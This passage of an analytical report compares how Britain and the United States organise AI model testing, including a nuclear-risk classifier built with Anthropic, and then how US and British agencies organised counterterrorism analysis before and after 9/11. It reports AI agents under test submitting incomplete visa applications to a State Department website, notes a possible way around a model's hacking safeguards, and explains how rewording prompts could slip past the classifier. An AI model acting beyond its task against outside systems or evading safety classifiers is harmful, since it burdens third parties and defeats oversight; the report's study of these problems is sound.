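Cavanaugh and Camilleri would rather have the institute also help build a British industry that checks AI systems for customers. The government thinks this industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. AISI could expand Inspect, its free testing software, and help set the standards that firms must meet to win government contracts. This would make it less dependent on early access to new American models, though Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that ministers would first have to widen its mandate. An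 institute that helps an industry grow would also have a reason to be lenient with it.

No British law can fully solve the problem of September, because most of the leading developers are in the United States or China, outside Britain's jurisdiction. A regulator could demand a test before a model goes on sale in Britain, and the size of the market would give companies some reason to comply. But if the White House told them not to comply, they would have to disobey one government or delay the British launch. Burnham's measures of 30 November include a bill on cyber security for essential services, but they avoid this conflict for now by only asking AI developers to be transparent and to work with the institute.

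## The United States government: many agencies and a new coordinator

The United States has divided AI testing by subject among agencies that already had expertise in nuclear weapons, hacking or foreign threats, whereas Britain gathered most of its testing into one institute. Two administrations have tried to coordinate these American agencies. The latest attempt came in October 2026, when President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" and put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge.

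### Which agency knows what

An AI company that wants the government to test a model usually goes to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department. President Biden's administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, the center's core work hardly changed. It still tests whether models help with cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

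In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their existing agreements. Meta was not among the five companies. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and developers often gave it versions with reduced or missing safeguards.

The other agencies know things that CAISI's staff can't learn from a model alone:

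| Body | What it can see | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, Commerce Department | Unreleased models from five companies | No law establishes it |
| National Nuclear Security Administration, Energy Department | Secret knowledge of how nuclear weapons work | Still there, but the June 2026 order on frontier models doesn't name it |
| Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, Homeland Security Department | Alerts from detectors of airborne germs in American cities | The administration proposed in 2025 to break it up |
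| AI Security Center, National Security Agency (NSA) | Secret hacking methods and intercepted communications | Its agency gained the power to classify models |
| Intelligence agencies under Clayton | Reports on what hostile states and groups intend | Clayton's own office shrank in a reorganisation that began in 2025 |

A memorandum that Biden signed in October 2024 divided classified tests by subject, assigning nuclear risks to the National Nuclear Security Administration and cyberattacks to the NSA. An office in the Department of Homeland Security had written the department's report on how AI might help people make weapons of mass destruction. The Trump administration's main order on frontier models instead assigns the department's work to its cybersecurity agency. That suits an order about hacking, but makes it less clear who in the department now handles biological risks from AI.

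CAISI has the widest view of the models but the weakest position. Its budget is about an eighth of the British institute's, and lawmakers who wanted to give it permanent legal standing had not passed anything by May 2026. The White House also showed that it could choose the center's director. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, gave up his Anthropic shares and moved across the country to take the job, but lost it after four days. Tom's Hardware, citing the *Washington Post*, reports that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the administration over autonomous weapons. Chris Fall replaced him.

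In June the White House issued a directive restricting CAISI, which Gizmodo, following *The Wall Street Journal*, described as defanging the unit. CAISI was testing an important OpenAI model within weeks, so the directive evidently did not end its work with companies. But a center that can lose its director in four days and part of its role by a directive gives its analysts little protection from being overruled or disbanded.

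### TRAINS, the first attempt to connect them

In November 2024, the AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) announced a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), which it chaired. The first members came from the Defense Department, including the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories; the Homeland Security Department; and the National Institutes of Health. They were to develop tests together and jointly assess how models could threaten national security.

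In Hax and Majluf's ranking of ways to connect departments, TRAINS would be a permanent committee. Its members kept their posts at their own agencies, and its chair came from a small office that could ask the NSA or a nuclear laboratory to help with a test but could not order it to.

CAISI still convened the taskforce in May 2026, after the change of president, and described its members as experts who regularly give feedback on evaluations. Giving feedback is a smaller contribution than the joint assessments planned in 2024, although the members may also have done classified work.

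### A classifier for nuclear questions

One earlier project shows what the specialists can add. A question about uranium might come from a student, a patient worried about radiation or someone who wants to build a bomb. A company can't easily work out which answers would help the bomb-builder, because American law treats much of the knowledge needed to design a nuclear weapon as secret from the moment anyone discovers it. Anthropic's staff had no correct answers to compare with Claude's, and a government physicist who corrected Claude's mistakes in front of them could have broken the law.

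The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, began testing Claude in 2024. Its specialists then listed signs of a dangerous conversation in a form that people without security clearances could read, and Anthropic used the list to build a classifier. Anthropic's privacy commitments prevented it from sharing users' conversations for testing, so the partners tested the classifier on several hundred invented prompts.

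Anthropic published the results in August 2025. The classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons and flagged none of the harmless ones. Anthropic reported an overall accuracy of 96% for the classifier.

A few hundred prompts are too few to establish that false alarms are rare. If 100 of them were harmless and the classifier flags 3% of harmless conversations in general, it would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 100 (0.97^100 ≈ 0.048). The same classifier would flag 30,000 of a million harmless conversations about nuclear subjects. The detection rate also came from invented prompts, and a real weapons builder could try several wordings until one got through.

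The classifier had mixed results on real conversations. News from the Middle East led it to flag harmless discussions, which a second check cleared by looking at related conversations together. It also caught some of Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running.

Neither partner could have built the classifier alone. The specialists had to write down part of what they knew in a form that others could use, but they didn't have to work inside Anthropic or read its users' messages. Because their knowledge is written down, the classifier will keep working if they change jobs. Somebody with a clearance still has to update the list when a new route to a weapon becomes plausible.

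Anthropic offered the approach to other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. Part of it has spread, since CAISI's agreements of May 2026 support testing in classified environments. But classifiers built jointly with an agency do not seem to have become the usual method for other risks, for good reasons. Much of the dangerous knowledge in biology is in published journals, so a company can hire its own virologists to judge an answer. In cybersecurity, a defender and an attacker may ask for help with the same software flaw in the same words, so a secret list of warning signs would help less than knowing who is asking.

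### Three homes for one review

In the spring of 2026 the Trump administration changed its mind about who should test models before release. Anthropic's Mythos model, which was unusually good at hacking, had alarmed officials. In early May the White House's cyber office was discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI used by federal, state and local governments, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). CAISI announced its three new agreements at about the same time. On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the central decision to the NSA.

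*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, describes the order as a reduced version of a draft that Trump had been due to sign on 21 May. He rejected that draft hours before the planned signing, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns.

The text, which appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), works in three steps:

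1. Agencies develop a secret set of tests for cyber abilities and a threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government together choose those partners, so that banks or power companies, for example, can repair their systems before the model reaches more people.

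Each step is voluntary for the developer, and the order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or clearance for new models. The order covers only cyber abilities, so a model that gave excellent advice on growing a dangerous virus but wrote poor code would not become a covered model.

The law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor notes that the order could have given the decision to a civilian standards body such as the Commerce Department. The NSA knows more about real attacks and can test a model against secret methods, while CAISI knows the companies and has tested far more kinds of risk. Under the order, the head of CAISI's parent institute is only one of several people the lead agencies consult.

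The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists ways in which the review could miss a risk: developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short. It also notes that the Treasury, which leads a new clearinghouse for software flaws under the same order, had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in the 2027 budget.

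### Did the government approve GPT-5.6?

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 arrived before the new process was ready. In late June the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release, and Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that Sam Altman discussed the model with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Altman told his staff that this arrangement was not the company's "preferred long term model" for releases. The government approved by name each of the roughly 20 partners that received a preview, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*.

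CAISI tested GPT-5.6, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer officials' questions. On 7 July OpenAI announced that it would make the model available to everyone on 9 July. A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the government had approved the release. A White House official denied this: "No such permission is required or granted." The official said that companies alone decide the timing and scope of their releases.

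The official was right about the order, but the Commerce Department had used a much stronger power on Anthropic the month before. On 12 June it issued an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. In response, Anthropic switched off both models for all customers. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the directive the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

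OpenAI was therefore free to refuse the request, but it had just seen the department that made such requests force a competitor's best models off the market. That very likely affected its decision. Fortune (2026) treats the two cases as part of one shift in how the government handles frontier AI.

CAISI and the officials who control exports work for the same secretary, so a finding about a model could reach someone with legal power very quickly. OpenAI at least knew that GPT-5.6 was being tested and could answer questions about the tests. Anthropic said the government was worried about a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards against hacking but had given the company no detailed written support for this concern. Anthropic considered the problem narrow. Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, reported on 1 July that the department had lifted the controls without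 ever explaining them. Anthropic therefore had no good way to show the analysts a mistake if they had made one.

### A secret threshold

On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework by the deadline. It would not reveal the framework's contents or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported the next day that only participating companies would see the details. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

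Keeping the tests secret is defensible because a developer who knew them could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a published test might teach hackers something. But this doesn't explain why the procedure has to be secret too. Knowing how long a review takes or who can appeal a result wouldn't help anyone break into a network.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so nobody outside can catch an error. The article proposes that independent, federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models and leave the final decision to the agencies. These centres have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and don't depend on AI companies for money. The article also recommends that the government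 publish the criteria a company must meet to qualify as a trusted partner.

An assessor of this kind would improve checks on the technical work. It would be less independent of the government than of the companies, because the centres the article suggests already work under Defense Department contracts, and the NSA is part of that department. A centre might hesitate to tell its main customer that the threshold is wrong.

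### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 in a post on Truth Social, his social network. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* quotes its task as coordinating the government's effort to ensure that "America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", and also to protect Americans' interests. (Trump had ordered agencies five days earlier to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence" in many official documents.)

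Clayton's three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* also lists Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as members, and Sacks and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice as outside participants. The Force is a cross-cutting team, since its leaders all have other jobs. Reports of its launch give no staff numbers, and the White House had published little about it.

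STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) reports that the Super Intelligence Force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and will consider how the government could use its existing powers to respond better to incidents. The Force, which Congress did not create, can recommend a new rule, but Congress or an agency with the necessary authority would have to make it.

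The Force has 120 days to report, until the start of February 2027. Under its reported charter, it is to advise on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation. It is also to consider whether laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about break-ins and attempts to get around their safeguards.

At its first meeting, in mid-October, the Force set up committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. It assigned the study of the risks to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) lists the study's subjects as cybersecurity and infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models. According to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*, Sacks leads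 the council and the study will draw on experts including Nobel laureates. Sacks's reported objections stopped the stronger order in May, so those who favour more oversight will want to see which experts he picks and whether the council publishes their disagreements.

None of the Force's four leaders comes from the Commerce Department, and the Force's relation to CAISI is unclear. For now, CAISI tests models and the Force prepares advice, but they could conflict over standards for advanced models, which are in the Force's charter and are also CAISI's speciality. CAISI's test results would be an obvious source for the risk study, but a council of outside scientists could write it without them.

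Other departments have started to set up their own links to the Force. On 5 November the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force, which includes the FBI and the department's national security division. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), it will organise the department's AI cases, keep investigators from interfering with each other's work and serve as the main contact for Clayton's group. With TRAINS, the clearinghouse and the two new task forces, the government now has at least four bodies that coordinate work on AI risks, and meetings with them could easily take up much of the time of CAISI's small staff.

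### What the White House accord adds

Clayton also has to put the companies' promises into practice. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it provides for internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor. These roughly match the oversight and assurance duties in the EU's Code of Practice. The accord is voluntary, and Trump describes it as "morally binding".

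Clayton, a former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises American stock markets, has pointed to its methods as a model. At companies listed on those markets, a committee of independent directors hires and oversees the financial auditor, so a chief executive who dislikes its findings can't simply dismiss the auditor. If the accord's committees work the same way, an analyst whose warning an executive has rejected could also take it to the committee or the auditor. The analyst would gain much less if executives chose the auditor.

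Financial auditors check a company against detailed accounting rules, while an AI auditor has mostly the company's own framework, which the company can rewrite. In the first AI audits, auditors may therefore find that a developer followed rules that were too weak.

Clayton said after the Force's first meeting that it had agreed on how to carry out the accord. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), he says Americans want to know that the government is "requiring" laboratories to address harm. The accord is voluntary, however, and does not require them to do so, which may be why the Force is considering compulsory reports.

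### How near the president?

An incident that summer shows why a coordinator could be useful. Between May and August 2026, AI agents that Anthropic was testing submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. The State Department runs the website but doesn't study AI agents. CAISI studies models but doesn't protect other departments' websites, and the Justice Department would decide whether anyone had broken the law. Clayton said the government immediately told Anthropic to help the affected bodies fix their systems and prevent a repeat. Companies and other departments are likely to respond to someone who reports to the president, an advantage TRAINS never had.

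He also has information that a civilian tester lacks. If CAISI finds that a model can write malicious software, his agencies may know which foreign group is looking for that capability. Governments rarely combine threat intelligence and capability evaluation at such a senior level.

The same position makes it harder to bring unwelcome news. The Force's first task is to keep America ahead, and Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high." If CAISI found that the leading American model was too dangerous to release for three months, Clayton would have to present that finding to a president who has promised not to stifle AI. He would do so as the head of a group meant to keep the country from losing its lead through such delays. He might present it anyway, but the people who wrote the finding would know all this beforehand and remember what happened to Burns.

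An intelligence chief may also give more weight to spying than to incidents that nobody directed, such as AI agents filling in the visa forms. After the first meeting, Clayton talked about commercial and foreign spying on AI companies, citing an OpenAI employee whom the FBI had accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room. Spying is a serious problem, and his agencies are trained to look for it.

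The government could keep the coordinator near the president while protecting the testers from White House pressure. Congress could establish CAISI in law, give it a director whom the White House can't remove without cause, and grant it the right to publish its results. A simpler step would be for the Force to publish the science council's findings separately from its own recommendations in February, so that readers could see where Clayton and his colleagues had accepted a risk that the scientists warned about.

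## Terrorism analysis in the United States: regional desks, centres and pooled data

Over about forty years, the American government placed terrorism analysis in several parts of its intelligence system. The CIA's regional divisions did the work first. Then the CIA built a centre that cut across those divisions, Congress set up a national centre above the agencies, and in 2015 the CIA reorganised most of its work into centres, some regional and some not. The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into al-Qaeda's attacks of 11 September 2001, read the secret files and interviewed the analysts. Few other placements of risk analysts have been examined so closely.

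### From regional divisions to a centre

The CIA's Directorate of Operations, which recruits spies, divided the world into regions. According to *Counterterrorism Evolves*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, a regional division at headquarters set the priorities for each station abroad, and everyone assumed that headquarters existed to support the field. Analysts worked in a separate Directorate of Intelligence. The regional structure suited the terrorism of the 1970s, when most groups had a state sponsor or wanted a state of their own, usually in the Middle East, so an officer who knew Lebanon also knew the groups there.

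Regional desks worked much less well for a group that trained in one region and attacked in another. After attacks at the Rome and Athens airports, and a report by a task force under Vice President George Bush, the CIA created the Counterterrorist Center in 1986. According to EncycloSearch, an online encyclopaedia, the idea came from Dewey Clarridge, a senior operations officer who wanted one group to look at terrorism worldwide. The Center put analysts and operators together and took in staff from other agencies, including the FBI, which handles terrorism inside the United States. It officially reported to the director of the CIA, but most of its chiefs came from the operations side and in practice looked to the head of operations for guidance.

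The arrangement let analysts get stations in several countries to look for the same thing, and the Center gave the FBI leads that helped the bureau capture suspects abroad. After a bomb destroyed an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, in 1988, killing 270 people, early evidence pointed to Syria and then Iran, but the Center reserved judgement. In 1991, FBI technicians traced a fragment of the bomb's timer to Libya with the Center's help. The Center also kept its budget through the 1990s while other parts of the CIA lost theirs, which is a good argument for giving a subject its own unit.

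### Two men nobody followed

In January 2000 the CIA tracked several al-Qaeda suspects to a meeting in Kuala Lumpur, including Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, who were later among the hijackers of 11 September 2001. The suspects flew on to Bangkok, where the CIA lost them. The CIA knew that Mihdhar held an American visa, but it didn't put him on the State Department's watchlist or tell the FBI about the visa. In March a cable reported that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. Several people in the CIA's Bin Laden unit opened the cable but did not act on it.

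The 9/11 Commission explains that the unit's desk officers did not own cases from start to finish as FBI agents did, so when the trail went cold the officer responsible had moved on to other things. A CIA official on loan to the FBI, whom the Commission calls "John", compared the CIA's approach to a zone defence, in which each player guards an area, and the FBI's to marking individual opponents. In May 2001 John reread the old cables, including those about the visa and the flight to Los Angeles, and concluded that "something bad was definitely up." The arrangement was meant to overcome the habit of thinking by region, but John was worrying about Southeast Asia, so he didn't check whether the men were in the United States.

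On 11 June, analysts from both agencies met the FBI agents in New York who were investigating al-Qaeda's bombing of an American warship, the USS *Cole*, and showed them photographs from the Kuala Lumpur meeting. The CIA analyst knew about Mihdhar's visa, but nobody asked him about it, and he later said he had no authority to answer the FBI's questions about CIA information. An FBI analyst had read intercepted messages about the Kuala Lumpur meeting, but their markings barred her from sharing them with criminal investigators without permission. Mihdhar received a new visa on 13 June and landed in New York on 4 July.

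"Mary", an FBI analyst on loan to the Bin Laden unit, finally put the facts together after John asked her to go through the files in her free time. On 21 August she found the cable about Los Angeles and understood it immediately. Three days later, both men were on the watchlist. The FBI marked its request for the New York office to find Mihdhar "routine", which allowed 30 days, and the office gave it to an agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. Experienced criminal investigators wanted to help, but an analyst at headquarters told them they couldn't, because she misunderstood "the wall", a set of rules that kept some intelligence away from criminal investigations.

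Placement explains only part of this. The Center had staff from both agencies, yet the decisive cable lay in its files for 17 months. Lending staff between agencies did eventually work, since Mary was on loan, but only because a colleague had a hunch and she had some spare time. Nobody was in charge of the case. In the 9/11 Commission's *Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004), James Pavitt, the CIA's head of operations, insists that everyone involved was responsible, and the head of the al-Qaeda unit recalls that he didn't think it was his job to direct what should be done. Another unit would not have helped if its staff had thought the same, but one named officer who had to account for Mihdhar every week might have.

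The NSA, which intercepts communications, could have worked out Hazmi's full name from its own database in early 2000, but it saw itself as a service for other agencies and waited for a request.

Better handling might not have prevented the attacks. The Commission doubts that watchlisting alone would have done so, because al-Qaeda had adapted when other operatives failed to enter the country. It thinks detaining the two men could have derailed the plot, but that finding them in the last three weeks would have taken luck as well as skill.

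### The Phoenix memo

In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix noticed that an "inordinate number" of people he had reason to investigate were attending flight schools in Arizona. He wrote to headquarters and two agents in New York that Bin Laden might be sending students to such schools. He wanted the FBI to list the schools, build contacts with them, look at applicants' visas, and discuss his theory with the intelligence agencies. Nobody acted on his proposals. The managers of the two headquarters units he had addressed the memo to didn't see it until after the September 11 attacks.

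The FBI got this warning because it placed staff in regional offices. An analyst in Washington would probably not have noticed who was enrolling at flight schools in Arizona. But the same regional structure also made the FBI unlikely to act on it. Each of the 56 field offices largely set its own priorities, and the Bureau judged agents on arrests and convictions, which a long intelligence inquiry might never produce. The New York office ran all Bin Laden cases, so other offices got no credit for working on them.

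Still, the agent did send his memo to the central units that specialised in his subject, but they had too few people to make much use of it. Dale Watson, the FBI's head of counterterrorism, told the Commission that he had two analysts working on the threat from Bin Laden and would have liked 500. The FBI also had no effective system for finding out what its own agents had learned. A more centralised FBI with the same two analysts and the same computers could have overlooked the memo just as easily.

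The FBI's internal problem is plainer in the case of Zacarias Moussaoui, an Islamic extremist arrested the next month after behaving suspiciously at a flight school in Minnesota. Although the FBI and CIA were supposedly uncooperative, the CIA's director heard about the FBI's investigation weeks before the FBI's own assistant director for counterterrorism did. The FBI's acting director first heard of it on 11 September.

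The CIA's leaders read about Moussaoui under the heading "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". It changed nothing, because nobody had decided beforehand that flying lessons were a sign of danger. (The agent in Phoenix hadn't been thinking of suicide pilots either.)

### Analysts with no time to think ahead

Strategic analysis looks for patterns and gaps over months or years to decide what to watch for. Tactical analysis helps with a particular case, for example by working out who owns a telephone number. The Center had 30 to 40 analysts, and most of their work concerned collecting intelligence. Its warning work had been weak for years, and the CIA's inspector general criticised it in 1994.

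*The Performance of the Intelligence Community*, a 9/11 Commission staff statement, describes one attempt at broader analysis. By 1998 an analyst at the Center had written a long paper on Bin Laden's whole organisation, but her supervisor thought it unpublishable and divided the subject into four papers for four other analysts. Two of these took more than two years to appear, and the other two were still unfinished on 11 September 2001. The director, George Tenet, had recognised the weakness in late 2000. The Center set up a branch for strategic assessments in July 2001, and its chief started work on 10 September. The branch's roughly ten new posts were considered a major bureaucratic victory.

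American analysts knew how to do better. Since Pearl Harbor they had developed a method for avoiding surprise attacks, mostly with the Soviet Union in mind, which the Commission reduces to four steps:

1. Imagine how an enemy might attack.
2. Work out which signs would precede the most dangerous kinds of attack.
3. Collect intelligence on those signs.
4. Build defences against those attacks, or at least arrange for an earlier warning.

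Analysts applied the method to al-Qaeda's possible use of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the Center never applied it to aircraft. If it had, the Commission argues, analysts would soon have seen that terrorists who wanted to crash an airliner needed a pilot who could fly a large jet and was willing to die. They would have added flight training to the list of signs, and the reports from Phoenix and Minnesota would have reached people who were looking for them.

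Placement contributed more to this failure than to the other two. The Commission's staff found the Center "effectively embedded" in the Directorate of Operations, where the next operation always took priority. Good analysts were reluctant to leave the Directorate of Intelligence for the Center. The Center had also taken over duties from officials elsewhere, including one who had coordinated terrorism analysis across the agencies and another responsible for warnings in general. When the Center neglected those duties, nobody else was doing them.

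By contrast, the FBI created a separate division in the late 1990s to strengthen strategic analysis, but this worked no better. The division got too little money, and the heads of the operational divisions resisted it. Its analysts often needed a friend in an operational squad to see the files. By September 2001 the FBI had never completed an assessment of the overall terrorist threat to the United States. The CIA's analysts had the opposite problem, because they could see the material but lacked time to think about it. AI companies could have either problem. Investigators who spend all day closing accounts may never ask what next year's misuse will look like, and a separate institute set up to study that question may not learn about the accounts.

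John McLaughlin, then the CIA's deputy director, did not regret the missing overview. He told the Commission that the Center's many papers "dramatically eclipsed" anything a new national estimate, a joint assessment by the agencies, could have offered. He said that estimates take a long time and that negotiation waters them down. But officials still disagreed about whether al-Qaeda was a nuisance that killed a few dozen Americans or a new kind of danger, and a new estimate might have forced that disagreement into the open. The last estimate on terrorism before the attacks dated from 1997 and mentioned Bin Laden in three sentences.

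### Had the agencies failed to adapt?

The political scientist Amy Zegart argues that the causes of these failures long predate 2001. *September 11 and the Adaptation Failure of U.S. Intelligence Agencies* presents evidence that policymakers knew about the terrorist threat and the need to reorganise, but could not carry out reforms that several commissions had urgently recommended. Her book *Spying Blind* follows the CIA and the FBI separately. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Amy Zegart Guest-Blogging This Week* summarises her three explanations: people inside the agencies resisted change, politicians and career officials had little to gain from pushing it through, and American government divides power among too many bodies. She counts 23 missed opportunities to disrupt the plot.

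Anyone who explains a disaster afterwards risks finding failure everywhere. In the blog post *9/11*, Zegart (2007) responds to this concern by saying that she spent two years tracing every unclassified recommendation for intelligence reform made between 1991 and 2001. She found 340 in a dozen studies, all made before the attacks.

That is a strong reply to the charge of hindsight, but the number of recommendations doesn't show that they were good. *How Intelligent Is Intelligence Reform?* (Rovner, Long and Zegart, 2006) contains a reply to Zegart's article by Joshua Rovner and Austin Long, and her answer. The question in the title is a fair one, because an agency that ignores bad advice has not failed to adapt, and a reorganisation can do harm. But some of the ignored advice was clearly relevant. A 1992 study for the CIA's director proposed strengthening the role of the official responsible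 for warnings. The idea made little progress under later directors, and the Commission found that the methods for warning of surprise attacks had hardly been used against al-Qaeda.

The same agencies had also done much better for a few weeks without any reorganisation. In December 1999 Jordan arrested 16 al-Qaeda terrorists, and an American customs agent caught Ahmed Ressam bringing explosives in from Canada, apparently to bomb Los Angeles airport. The FBI, which normally shared almost no information, shared a great deal, and local police and airport managers received intelligence they had never seen before. The Commission thinks it helped that people were already nervous about computer failures at the new year, and that Ressam's arrest was on every news programme. This is consistent with Zegart's explanations, since a crisis temporarily changes officials' incentives, but it is harder to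 explain if the agencies' structure was the only problem.

### A national centre

The Center's position inside the CIA limited its influence over other agencies. In December 1998 Tenet, who as CIA director also coordinated the other intelligence agencies, declared in a memo that "we are at war" with al-Qaeda and wanted no resources spared. The head of the NSA thought the memo applied only to the CIA, while CIA officials, who believed they were already doing all they could, thought it was meant for the other agencies. Tenet did not control the other agencies' budgets, and the agencies in the Defense Department spent about 80% of the money.

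In May 2003 the government opened the Terrorist Threat Integration Center as a joint venture of the CIA, the FBI and the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security. It analysed intelligence its members had collected and, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center, had no authority to collect its own. The 9/11 Commission listed it among several groups analysing terrorism at the same time, including the CIA's older Counterterrorist Center and a unit at the Defense Intelligence Agency.

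The Commission wanted to build a National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC) on that foundation, and Congress created one in 2004. The Congressional Research Service's *The 9/11 Commission and a National Counterterrorism Center* describes the proposed centre as a "knowledge bank" for the whole government, which would pool foreign and domestic intelligence and also plan joint operations. Staff would come from the agencies, and the head of the centre would help evaluate their performance; otherwise, an analyst on loan from the CIA would have good reason to please that agency.

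The 2004 law lets NCTC propose which agency should do what, but its director cannot direct the agencies' execution of counterterrorism operations. Congress also kept the CIA's Counterterrorist Center. This protected the agencies' chains of command, but NCTC could know more about a suspect than anyone else and still have to persuade another agency to pursue the suspect.

### Fourteen failures on Christmas Day

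On 25 December 2009 Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a 23-year-old Nigerian, tried to blow up a passenger plane as it approached Detroit. The bomb in his underwear failed to detonate. Al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen was behind the attempt.

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010) identified 14 points of failure, which Government Executive's *Senate probe finds 14 failures in Christmas bomb attempt* (2010) describes as human, technological and policy failures. Fox News listed some of them. NCTC's Watchlisting Office did not look for further information that might have put Abdulmutallab on a watchlist. The NSA did not pursue opportunities to learn more about him or nominate him for a watchlist based on the information it already had. Analysts did not connect key reports that partly identified him.

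Investigators disagreed about what kind of failure this was. The White House (2010) blamed analysts for not combining what the government already knew into "a coherent story". According to ASIS International's *9-11 Commission Co-Chairs* (2010), Lee Hamilton and Tom Kean, who had led the 9/11 Commission, also called it a failure of analysis, not of sharing. They had some reason to see it that way, since the sharing reforms were largely their proposal. The Senate committee replied "we respectfully disagree" and wrote that some of the errors were the same as those before 9/11. The Spokesman-Review quotes the committee's conclusion that "NCTC failed to fulfill its mission".

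Newsday describes NCTC as the only agency that could access all intelligence and law enforcement information, while CBS News reports the committee's finding that analysts lacked the technology they needed. Both can be true, because an analyst may have legal permission to use a dozen databases but still have to search each one separately, guessing at a different spelling of a person's name each time.

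NCTC's lack of power over other agencies may have contributed to the failure, but its own office did not need anyone's permission to do more research on Abdulmutallab.

The last of the 14 points recalls John's worries about Malaysia. Analysts had focused on what the Yemeni group might do to Americans in Yemen and had given less thought to the group attacking the United States. Emptywheel's blog post *Nine Years After 9/11, Intelligence Community Still Missing Threats to US* (2010) quotes the committee as blaming competing priorities, and names NCTC's counterterrorism analysts among those who had this focus, even though their remit was global.

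Afterwards, according to the Daily Herald, the office that oversees NCTC assigned a team of analysts there to pursue individual threats exhaustively and identify what other agencies should do next. The team's role was close to that of the case manager whom nobody had appointed for Mihdhar, but other agencies still had to carry out the steps it identified.

### Britain's joint centre

Britain also pooled its analysts after 2001, but inside an existing agency. The Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre (JTAC) opened in June 2003 at the headquarters of MI5, the domestic security service. MI5's *Introduction to Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre (JTAC)* explains that the centre assesses all intelligence on international terrorism at home and abroad, sets threat levels and issues warnings. Its staff are seconded from the police, government departments and other agencies. The Irish Times' *Authorities now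 forced to rely on vigilant citizens and visible police presence* lists JTAC members from MI6, the foreign intelligence service, and from the transport department's security section.

Someone seconded from the transport department knows how an airport works and whom to call there, and can return to the department with a better understanding of how terrorists think. But the department can recall the people it seconds, or send those it can most easily spare.

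JTAC works especially closely with MI5's counterterrorism branch, so its analysts are near the investigators but do not run the investigations. That ought to protect their time better than the CIA's arrangement did. Their independence is less certain, because JTAC reports to MI5's director general even though MI5 calls it the country's independent authority on terrorism assessment. A governance board of senior officials from the intelligence agencies and policy departments provides some balance, according to MI5's *Joint State Threats Assessment Team*, but the director general has ultimate responsibility.

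The model has spread within MI5. A similar team has assessed spying, assassination and other threats from foreign states since 2017, and JTAC now also sets the threat level for Northern Ireland-related terrorism in Northern Ireland. Both changes suggest that the government likes the arrangement, but they don't show that it gives better warnings. In May 2005 JTAC lowered the national threat level, and on 7 July suicide bombers killed 52 people in London. Neither one misjudgement nor years without an attack would be enough to show how well a centre works.

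### The CIA turns itself into centres

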